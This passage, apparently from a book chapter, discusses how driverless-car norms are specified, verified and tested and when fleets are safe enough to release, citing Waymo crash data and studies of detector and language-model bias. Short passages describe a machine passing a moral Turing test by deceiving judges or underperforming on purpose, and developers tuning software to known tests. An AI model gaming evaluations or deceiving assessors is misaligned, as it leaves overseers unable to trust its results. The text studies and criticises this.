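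An outside check works even if the model produces no text, because a path is a list of positions and times. The check also needs the cyclist's position. If this comes from the same network that planned the path, one mistake can make both the path and the check wrong. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving model still produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, partly so that the car can check its plans while driving. Independent sensors and software would make such a check even more reliable.

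Developers can state a norm, train a learned model to follow it, and check the model's planned paths against it, but only the check can reject a particular path before the car drives it. Training still matters, because a check that intervenes constantly is in effect driving the car, usually by braking. The exact version of the norm should therefore be in the check, where outsiders can read it, and the model should be trained so that the check rarely has to intervene.

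### Should regulators write for code?

Someone has to choose the 1.5 metres and decide whether the gap takes priority over the line. Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair argue that this is the regulators' job. SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), from a Swedish road safety research centre, summarises their argument, which goes roughly like this:

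1. EU and German rules for automated vehicles use abstract language meant for human readers.
2. Software needs numbers and exact logic, and has to work with incomplete perception and uncertain predictions.
3. Someone therefore has to translate the rules, and they are so vague that very different translations are possible.
4. If regulators don't provide the translation, manufacturers will.
5. Private companies should not make ethical decisions that strongly affect public safety.
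6. So regulators need to write much more precise rules.

The steps about translating norms into software are convincing, because even the simple norm about cyclists required a dozen or so decisions, and a company could make each of them in its own favour without clearly breaking the law. The claim about private companies is right for the numbers in a planner that determine how much risk other people bear, but it is too strong if it covers every number, because no authority could set them all.

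Precise rules may need regular revision, because a number that suits today's sensors may be too lax in five years. Regulators already revise technical rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how to approve fully automated vehicles, has changed since 2022, and its current version dates from March 24, 2026. If regulators avoid this work by writing vague rules, companies have to update the meaning themselves.

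A related worry is that detailed rules could lock in one design. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), researchers at the European Commission's research centre, hold in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that safety requirements should set the performance of automated vehicles and not dictate how they operate. Norms written for code can do this. A regulator could require a gap of at least 1.5 metres in 999 of every 1,000 passes at up to 50 km/h, define how to measure it, and let the maker choose between constraints, rulebooks and a learned model. The regulator would also have to publish the main priorities, because a target for the gap doesn't settle whether the car may cross the line to achieve it.

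The more serious problem is that makers could game the target. A maker could tune its cars to leave exactly 1.5 metres and then cut in sharply, or to keep the gap while driving through a puddle and soaking the cyclist. Regulators can't anticipate every trick, so they should keep the general duty to drive carefully alongside the numerical targets. A car that soaks a cyclist would breach that duty even if it left 1.5 metres.

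## Testing whether a car follows the norms

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing without traffic lights as a driverless car approaches. The car should let them go first, without making them hurry or jump back. To find out whether a car follows this norm, one has to answer three questions that test results often blur together:

- Does the software meet its specification?
- Does the specification capture the norm?
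- Does the car behave well in situations that no specification covers?

*Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper from 2024, shows how the first two can come apart. Its simulated car has to satisfy this formula:

always (a pedestrian is on the crossing → the car is not on it) and eventually (the car reaches its destination)

The formula leaves out people waiting at the kerb. A car that speeds up whenever it detects someone waiting, so that nobody dares to step out, still satisfies it. A car that brakes at the last moment and stops a hand's width from the crossing also satisfies it.

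The numbers in a specification can also be wrong. In the same simulation, hitting the pedestrian had a cost of 8, and the researchers tried several limits on the risk the car could accept. As the limit rose from 0.1 to 1 to 5, the car stopped closer to the crossing. At a limit of 10, it hit the pedestrian, which its settings allowed. Even a collision that was certain to happen had a cost of only 8, so a limit of 10 presumably ruled nothing out.

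A car can also meet a sensible specification and then encounter something the specification's writers never considered, such as a person kneeling on the crossing to pick up spilled shopping. In an opinion piece for CTech, Igal Raichelgauz, founder of the driving-software company Autobrains, cites a 2026 recall of about 3,800 Waymo vehicles that could drive into flooded roads. An experienced driver knows that standing water may hide a washed-out road, even if no instructor mentioned it. Hölzer warns of an "ODD fallacy", the assumption that a car that drives well in one operational design domain (ODD) will drive well in others.

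### Formal verification and online checking

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the software satisfies a specification in every situation the model covers. It can rule out failures that no tester would think to look for. But it needs exact rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) point out in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that traffic rules are too vague to verify or monitor until someone has formalised them. They formalised rules for dual carriageways, which are an easier setting than town streets.

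Rule 170 of Britain's Highway Code tells drivers at a junction to wait for "a gap large enough for you to do so safely". *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) represents that gap as free space in front of the car, though someone still has to decide how large it must be. The paper turns the rule into a timed automaton, a model made of states and clocks that a computer can check exhaustively. It combines this with checks in simulation, which can reveal where the model differs from the simulated car.

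According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), verification before deployment can cover only certain classes of situation. Online checking addresses this by verifying the car's plan while it drives. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) describes a monitor that calculates which positions the car could reach within a set time, given what the pedestrian seems to intend, and checks whether any are unsafe.

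The result depends on how the monitor predicts pedestrians' movements. A car doing 30 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared takes about 2.6 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4 metres, and one running at 4 metres per second covers more than 10. If the monitor allows only for walking, it can ignore anyone more than 4 metres from the car's path. If it also allows for anyone starting to run, the car has to slow down for almost everybody on the pavement and would hardly move on a busy street.

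*SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, always keeps a fail-safe plan ready to bring the car to a safe state. It guarantees that the car will not collide with anyone as long as other road users follow the traffic rules it assumes. This guarantee is strong among law-abiding drivers but much weaker at a crossing near a school, where a child may break the rules.

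### Simulations, test tracks and old crashes

In a simulator, testers can vary the pedestrian's speed, when the pedestrian steps out, the light, the position of a parked van and the car's speed. Ten values for each make 100,000 combinations, most of them uneventful, so testers need a good way to choose which ones to run. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method for selecting test cases and comparing the car's driving with real human driving.

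Passing thousands of tests does not rule out frequent failures across a large fleet. If a car yields in all of 3,000 randomly chosen simulated crossings, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 crossings. A fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians at crossings every day could still fail about 100 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the simulated crossings resemble real ones.

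Simulated pedestrians often follow a script, like the other road users in the tests of the Munich planner, so they may walk into a car that a real person would have waited for. But a simulated pedestrian with realistic reactions steps back if the car keeps coming, so the car avoids a collision and passes the test even though it made the pedestrian give way. Testers therefore have to record whether the pedestrian had to change course, as well as whether the car hit them.

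Closed tracks add real brakes, sensors and wet tarmac. Mcity (2020), the University of Michigan's test centre, proposes a track test in three parts. "Accelerated evaluation" concentrates on the most common risky situations, "behavior competence" covers a wide range of ordinary ones, and "corner cases" push the car towards the limits of its operational design domain. For our norm, the three parts might use a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, ordinary crossings by day and night, and someone crossing in heavy rain. The corner cases come closest to testing how the car behaves without a specification, but they include only situations that a tester has thought of.

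Track tests can also measure the wrong thing. Standard tests of collision avoidance measure how well a car brakes in an emergency, but careful drivers mostly avoid emergencies. When engineers put Waymo's car through these tests, they could not run most of them as designed. In tests with a hidden pedestrian, the car could detect the dummy before it moved and slow down early, so the planned emergency never happened.

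Replaying recorded crashes in simulation shows whether the software would have avoided them. In 2021 Waymo published a study based on 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every collision when it replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle. This is good evidence about mistakes that human drivers make, but replays can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make. For example, Waymo could not have learned from records of human crashes that its cars might misclassify waiting for a school bus as blocking its way.

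### The safety case

No single method answers all three questions, so a company has to combine them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument has to address. Koopman led the drafting. The part about our crossing might look like this:

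- *Main claim:* within its operational design domain, the car yields to pedestrians at crossings.
- *Perception:* the sensors detect people early enough. The evidence is detection tests at different distances and in different light, with children as well as adults.
- *Prediction:* the software recognises when someone wants to cross. The evidence is a comparison with recordings of what pedestrians did next.
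- *Planning:* the car stops whenever the rule requires it. The evidence is a proof, plus simulations and track tests.
- *Specification:* the rule captures what pedestrians are owed. The evidence is interviews with pedestrians, including blind people and wheelchair users.
- *Monitoring:* the company will notice if any of these claims turns out to be false. The evidence is a record of near misses and what the company did about them.

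Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to see. An assessor can ask why the detection tests included no wheelchair users, which would be hard to do if they knew only that the car had passed 100,000 simulations. Once the cars are in service, assessors can test the whole argument against crash rates over millions of miles.

But the company writes its own safety case, and people who want to show that a product is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. A public inquiry found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, which helps if the assessor can see the raw evidence and doesn't depend on the company for future work. The standard doesn't define how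 safe a car has to be.

### The moral Turing test

Some philosophers have proposed testing a machine's moral competence as a whole instead of checking one norm at a time. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge questions a person and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Because talking well about morality differs from acting well, they also considered having the judge compare descriptions of what the person and the machine had done. For cars, judges could watch recordings of a hundred crossings and guess which cars had human drivers.

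Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that imitation is the wrong basis for such a test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by producing acceptable answers through poor reasoning. It could also pass while behaving worse than it is able to. For example, a car whose lidar can detect a child's feet under a parked van would pass if it ignored them and drove as most people would.

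Human driving is also a questionable model at crossings. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to yield. A car that copied this behaviour perfectly would be indistinguishable from a human driver and would treat people unfairly. Allen and his co-authors had seen part of the problem and suggested asking whether the human or the machine behaved *less* morally. Under that test, a machine gains nothing by copying human faults, but it could still pass by being no worse than an ordinary person.

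*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing the test is sufficient for acting morally, but not necessary. This reasonably answers the complaint that a good machine might fail for not seeming human. It doesn't solve the problem of deception, because a machine that passes by cheating is a counterexample to sufficiency. A regulator can also license a car without deciding whether it acts morally in the philosopher's sense.

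As an alternative, Arnold and Scheutz propose verifying systems that are transparent by design and represent their norms explicitly. If a car has a rulebook, an inspector could check that it ranks yielding above saving time. A planner that is one large network has no rulebook to inspect, so their standard would either exclude it or require a separate check on its output. Verification also can't show that the norms are the right ones, because a transparent formula can still ignore people at the kerb.

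### Common sense instead of dilemmas

In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas, Censi and colleagues want to test ethics as part of an ordinary driving test. We assume that people who pass a driving test have enough common sense to cope with situations it didn't include. De Freitas and colleagues argue that we probably shouldn't assume the same of driverless cars. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they think a car should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means that the car treats situations that seem alike in the same way, and "explainable" means that people can understand why it did what it did.

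At a pedestrian crossing, an examiner could check whether the car slows early enough for the pedestrian to notice, whether it does the same for the next pedestrian, and whether it moves off again when someone at the kerb is only waiting for a friend. These are much better tests than a choice between killing one person and killing five, because the car will face these situations every day and an examiner can watch what it does.

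The criteria can conflict, however. A car that stops for everyone standing near a kerb is predictable and uniform, but not reasonable. De Freitas and colleagues suggest ranking the aims, for instance with safety first, traffic rules second and the flow of traffic third, and deciding when and by how much a car may violate them. Ranking the aims raises the same difficulties as ranking rules in software. "Reasonable" is also hard to score, and two examiners may disagree about the person waiting for a friend. Their disagreement would at least be useful, because it would show where the norm is unclear.

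### Whom the cameras miss

A car can't yield to someone it hasn't detected. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images, on 8,311 street images. The images had labels for the age of 20,115 people, the gender of 16,070 and the skin tone of 3,513. The share of people the detectors missed was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned ones. The difference between women and men was about 1 point. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), drew attention to the study that August.

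The finding about skin tone did not hold in a later version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. This version uses the same eight detectors and the same numbers of labelled people, but the average gap is only 0.44 points and not statistically significant. The gap is also reversed, with lighter-skinned people missed slightly more often. Since the data look the same, the change probably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors. The gap for children remained, at 20.14 points. The table shows the revised average share of people missed.

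| Group | By day | At night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Only 591 of the labelled people were children, but all eight detectors missed them significantly more often than adults. Li and colleagues think size may explain this, since small people take up less of the image. If height in the image were all that mattered, a detector that first finds a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres would find a 1.2-metre child only at 34 metres. A car doing 50 km/h covers those 16 metres in just over a second.

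Newer work supports the revised result on skin tone. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested YOLO11, a widely used detector, and found only slight differences by gender and ethnicity, and somewhat better results for darker skin. It used general photographs rather than street scenes, so it provides little evidence about driving at night.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested how posture affects pedestrian detection. They ran eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. At a fairly low confidence threshold, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing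 the car, and 6.3 points more often than people with their backs to it. When a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the miss rate rose by about 21 points.

These results are particularly worrying at a crossing, where someone waiting at the kerb often stands with their legs together, someone crossing is side-on to the car, and a parked car hides people's legs. The best detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians, missed only 5.6% of people and had much smaller gaps, so better detectors may largely solve the posture problem. They may not do the same for children. In the study by Li and colleagues, a general-purpose version of Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.1% of adults but 26.6% of children. Neither of the 2025 studies compared children with adults, so it is unclear whether newer detectors have closed that gap.

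All these figures come from single camera images. A robotaxi's cameras capture a pedestrian in many successive images, and the car usually has lidar and radar too, so it will miss far fewer people. But none of the studies tested a robotaxi's own software, and the public can't tell how much of the gap for children remains in that software.

The standard tests also make such gaps hard to find. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) notes that two widely used collections of crossing videos have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that the usual score doesn't focus on the people who matter most for safety, since missing someone in a distant crowd is less serious than missing someone right in front of the car. A licensing authority could require separate results for children within stopping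 distance, by day and at night.

### Whom the software stops for

Even if a car detects everyone equally well, it may not yield to everyone equally. Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, and Yoldas and colleagues tested whether such models treat pedestrians alike. They had Qwen-3-VL, a model that interprets images, describe real street scenes in which someone was about to cross. They checked the descriptions by hand, removed any mention of the person's gender and discarded unsuitable descriptions, leaving 3,157. They then added a detail about the person, such as gender, religion or disability, changed nothing else, and asked each language model whether the car should stop.

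Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text didn't mention gender, but for 61% when it described them as female. It stopped for 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, though its rate fell to 95% for paralysed pedestrians. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, showed mostly statistically insignificant differences, and some of the significant ones were as small as half a percentage point.

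Changing one detail at a time is a good method because nothing else in the scene can explain a change in the model's answer. But it doesn't show why that detail changed the answer. The car may fail to stop for a paralysed person because of prejudice, or because the model inferred that the person could not be stepping into the road, which would be a failure of common sense.

The researchers also tested models that interpret images. They couldn't change just one detail in a photograph, so they compared the models' decisions with their guesses about the pedestrian. Under Qwen-2.5-VL's decisions, the car would stop for 7% of the people the model classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned. This evidence is weaker because the scenes differed in other ways too. GPT-4o couldn't be tested this way because it refused to guess people's ethnicity or gender, which is a sensible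 safeguard.

The most striking result is that the models contradicted themselves. The test used only images for which the model had already answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. When then asked whether the car should stop, the models mostly answered no. The median rate of stopping was 30% for the best model and 1% for the worst. Models this inconsistent are unfit to drive, whether or not they are also biased. The models tested were small and were given only still images, so the results don't show how a commercial car behaves. The method would work just as well on one, and a regulator could ask for the results.

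### Learning the test, changing the software

Once developers know the test cases, they can tune the software to pass them. Volkswagen did this deliberately with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. Developers can also do this without meaning to cheat, for example by adjusting a planner until it passes the same 500 crossings. The planner's results on those crossings then gradually stop predicting how it will handle others. An authority can reduce the problem by keeping some cases secret, varying the rest at random and replacing any that leak.

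Every test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. After the update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses, earlier evidence that they waited no longer applied. A company can rerun 100,000 simulations overnight, but repeating a full set of track tests might take weeks. If the stages of the software are separate, engineers can concentrate on retesting the parts that depend on the change. Retraining a single large network could alter its behaviour anywhere, including at crossings unrelated to the reason for the update. Under UL 4600, companies should keep the safety case up to date, which in practice means deciding after each change which evidence still applies.

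### Courtesy at the crossing

There is no agreed measure of courtesy, although pedestrians notice when it is missing. Testers can record how hard the car brakes, how far from the crossing it stops, and how soon it moves off after the pedestrian has passed. A car could score well on all three and still creep forward while an elderly man is halfway across. If testers add a penalty for creeping, they have to decide how fast a car can roll before the penalty applies, and whether it matters if the man notices.

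It wouldn't be enough for a car to copy courteous drivers, either. Yoldas and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians who smiled at them. That is pleasant between people, but a car that did the same would make people smile at a machine to cross the road, and a blind pedestrian may not know when to smile.

Testers could instead ask people what they think of the car's behaviour. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of how people judge realistic traffic scenes, discusses methods that combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. For the crossing, testers could invite people of different ages and abilities to walk in front of the car on a closed track, then ask whether they felt hurried and understood that it would stop. The answers would vary between people and probably between cities. But if most wheelchair users felt hurried and most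 other people didn't, the company would know what to fix, even without a general definition of courtesy.

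## How safe is safe enough for release

A safety case can show that a company has looked for the ways its car might fail, but not how much remaining risk is acceptable. The usual approach is to compare the cars with human drivers. Driverless cars have a *positive risk balance* if they cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. A licensing authority that applies this standard accepts that the cars will sometimes kill people, as long as more people would die without them.

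The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving made a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human driving, a condition of licensing. If the cars meet this condition, the Commission does not consider technically unavoidable risks a reason to keep them off the road. It added that introducing them "may be socially and ethically mandated". Traffic Technology Today summarised this as "ethically necessary", which is too strong. The Commission also opposed forcing anyone to use such cars, because no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom.

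### Lives lost to delay

The argument for release goes roughly like this:

1. Human driving kills a great many people, about 40,000 a year in the United States.
2. Driverless cars would kill fewer people over the same distance.
3. They would mostly replace human driving, not add to it.
4. So every year of delay costs lives.
5. A government should prevent deaths when it can do so at a reasonable cost.
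6. So it may allow the cars, and perhaps must.

In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled American road deaths under different release policies. One policy allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions they modelled, and over 30 years in all of them. In some conditions, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

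Releasing driverless cars early could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose they take over a tenth of American driving, and that tenth now kills 4,000 people a year. Cars 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars 75% safer would save 3,000. Releasing the first kind five years before the second is ready saves 2,000 lives. But if an early car causes a scandal and regulators ban all driverless cars for a year just as the better ones are ready, 3,000 more people die than would have without the ban. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, worried that pressure to expand too fast could cause such a setback, and pointed to Cruise as a warning.

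It is also doubtful that a city must allow robotaxis just because it may. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. Waymo replies that society doesn't have to choose between those and robotaxis, which is a good answer if the question is whether a city may allow them. But it is hard to accuse a city of killing people by delaying robotaxis without saying the same about every city that has not lowered its speed limits.

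### How many miles it takes

The second premise needs evidence, and deaths are too rare to supply it quickly. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, worked out how far the cars would have to drive. If they kill people at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, we need a distance so long that cars with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

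n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would need to travel at least 275 million miles or so, even if nobody died. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

Small improvements are much harder to prove. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than people do, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they are safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 500 years to drive that far. Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. If the cars cause 80% fewer deaths, they have about an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths in 580 million miles, which would be enough to show that they are at least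 as safe as people.

Counting injuries gives an answer sooner because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the minimum distance falls to 3.9 million miles. Crashes that set off an airbag are also fairly common, and they are easier to compare because an airbag fires whether or not anyone reports an injury. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, because a car could avoid most minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

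A company can't prove before release that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because only a large fleet can drive far enough to show this. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence comes in. For example, an authority could license a hundred cars, check their injury crashes after a few million miles, and then decide whether to allow a thousand.

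### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. The comparison gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, no matter who was at fault.

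The table shows Waymo's estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the counts as if the human figures were exact.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
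| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, probably because a driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

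Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275-million-mile threshold, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died. Zipper reports two fatal crashes in roughly the first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's responsibility. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this death rate is higher than the average for American drivers, about one death per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% below that average to more than four times it.

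Raifman's calculation also compares rates that are counted differently. Suppose two drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has had one in 100. National death rates are counted the first way, while a record of every fatal crash involving a Waymo car is counted the second way, which makes Waymo look worse. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take about two billion miles.

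### Who the cars are compared with

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard per mile than human drivers (95% interval: 60–75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

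The two studies differ most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. Much of this gap comes from the studies' different estimates of how often human drivers crash. The table shows crashes with injuries per million miles.

| City | People, according to Teoh and colleagues | People, according to Waymo | Waymo's cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
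| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

Waymo raises its crash figures for human drivers because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. This explains nearly all of the difference between its figures and those of Teoh and colleagues in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco. There, Teoh and colleagues included quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's method seems fairer, but even against the lower human figures, its cars would have 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes, depending on the city. This is only a rough check because the data come from different years.

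There is still little independent evidence on pedestrians and cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the interval ranged from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The evidence for large reductions for these groups therefore comes from Waymo's own analysis of its later miles, although anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

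Critics have several other objections to the comparison:

- *Easier roads.* Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, told Zipper that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving out freeways helps, but neither study could fully match the speed limits. The record also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison.
- *Empty cars.* A car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at fairly serious crashes across all companies and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, against 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They don't explain why airbags went off in Waymo's own cars 95% less often, since those fire in empty cars too.
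- *New software.* Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. At 3 million miles a week, four weeks would bring about 45 injury crashes at the human rate and 8 at Waymo's, so a serious decline would soon show. Deaths could take years.
- *Company reports.* The companies write the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read. When Jang had a language model read such descriptions, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which contact data showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. But the contact data also favour the driverless cars. In rear-end crashes, they were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

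Waymo's cars also have newer safety equipment than the average car, and Koopman sees this as a reason to compare them with newer cars. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models, so the age of the cars seems to matter little.

Taxi drivers might be a fairer comparison, but the evidence on them is weak. Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles, but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that finding. Waymo counts only three serious or fatal crashes by June 2026, so one or two more or fewer would change the rate a lot.

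Crashes per mile also leave out any extra driving. At 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, each human-driven mile that Waymo replaces prevents 82% of the injury crashes expected from that mile, while each extra mile adds 18% of that number. The overall effect depends on how many miles are replaced and how many are extra, so Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues that its service could cause more crashes overall only if it increased total driving by more than 80%. If about 48% of its miles carry no rider, as in California, a one-mile ride takes about 1.9 miles of driving. Replacing a one-mile trip in a private car then reduces expected injury crashes by about 65%, but replacing a bus ride may increase them because the bus still runs.

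### What other companies publish

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, but they don't have to report miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. According to Teoh and colleagues, the other companies publish little or no mileage.

A crash count is almost useless for judging safety without the number of miles driven. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's that a reasonable person might have reported, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there is not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. Waymo's record can't establish how safe other companies' cars are, because those cars have different sensors and software.

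An authority needs mileage data to apply a positive risk balance. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and place, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones. This would take companies very little work, since their cars already record the distance. An authority should make this reporting a condition of every licence.

### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

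Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. If driverless cars replaced those drivers, they would kill 50 people a year, 20 in vehicles and 30 on foot. The risk balance would be clearly positive because total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half.

The fleet fails the Ethics Commission's condition of lowering the risk for every road user equally, even if nearly everyone is safer overall because most people both walk and ride. Someone who is too young or too poor to use the cars, and who walks everywhere, doesn't get the safety benefit of riding in them.

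Refusing to license the fleet would also be hard to defend, because 50 more people would die each year without it. A better answer is to require a positive balance for each group of road users, and to limit where the cars may drive until they achieve it. If most of the extra pedestrian deaths happen on busy shopping streets, the authority can keep the cars off those streets or make them drive at 15 mph there. With these limits, the fleet might save slightly fewer than 60 lives inside vehicles, but it would no longer make passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

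### Mistakes that no sober person would make

Some driverless cars may be safer than human drivers on average but fail in ways that seem absurd. Zipper mentions robotaxis driving into floodwater and through a crime scene where police had drawn their guns. A Cruise car dragged a woman along the street after hitting her.

One view is that bizarre mistakes by driverless cars should count no more than ordinary ones. People whom a drunk driver would have killed have as much claim to protection as people killed by a software fault, and a regulator who reacts only to bizarre deaths will protect fewer people.

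This is right about the value of the lives, but a bizarre mistake, unlike an ordinary one, suggests that the software mishandles a whole type of situation. Every car in the fleet may have the same fault. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at once and blocked major junctions. Past averages provide little evidence about a fault if the conditions that trigger it have only just arisen.

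The company can also fix the fault in every car, so a good average does not justify leaving it in place. Suppose a fleet saves a net 50 lives a year, but a fault in heavy rain kills two people a year. Taking all the cars off the road for six months of repairs would result in about 25 more deaths. Parking them only when it rains would prevent the two deaths and preserve most of the benefit, so the net saving is a good reason to keep the service running at other times, but not in the rain.

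### People who never agreed to share the road

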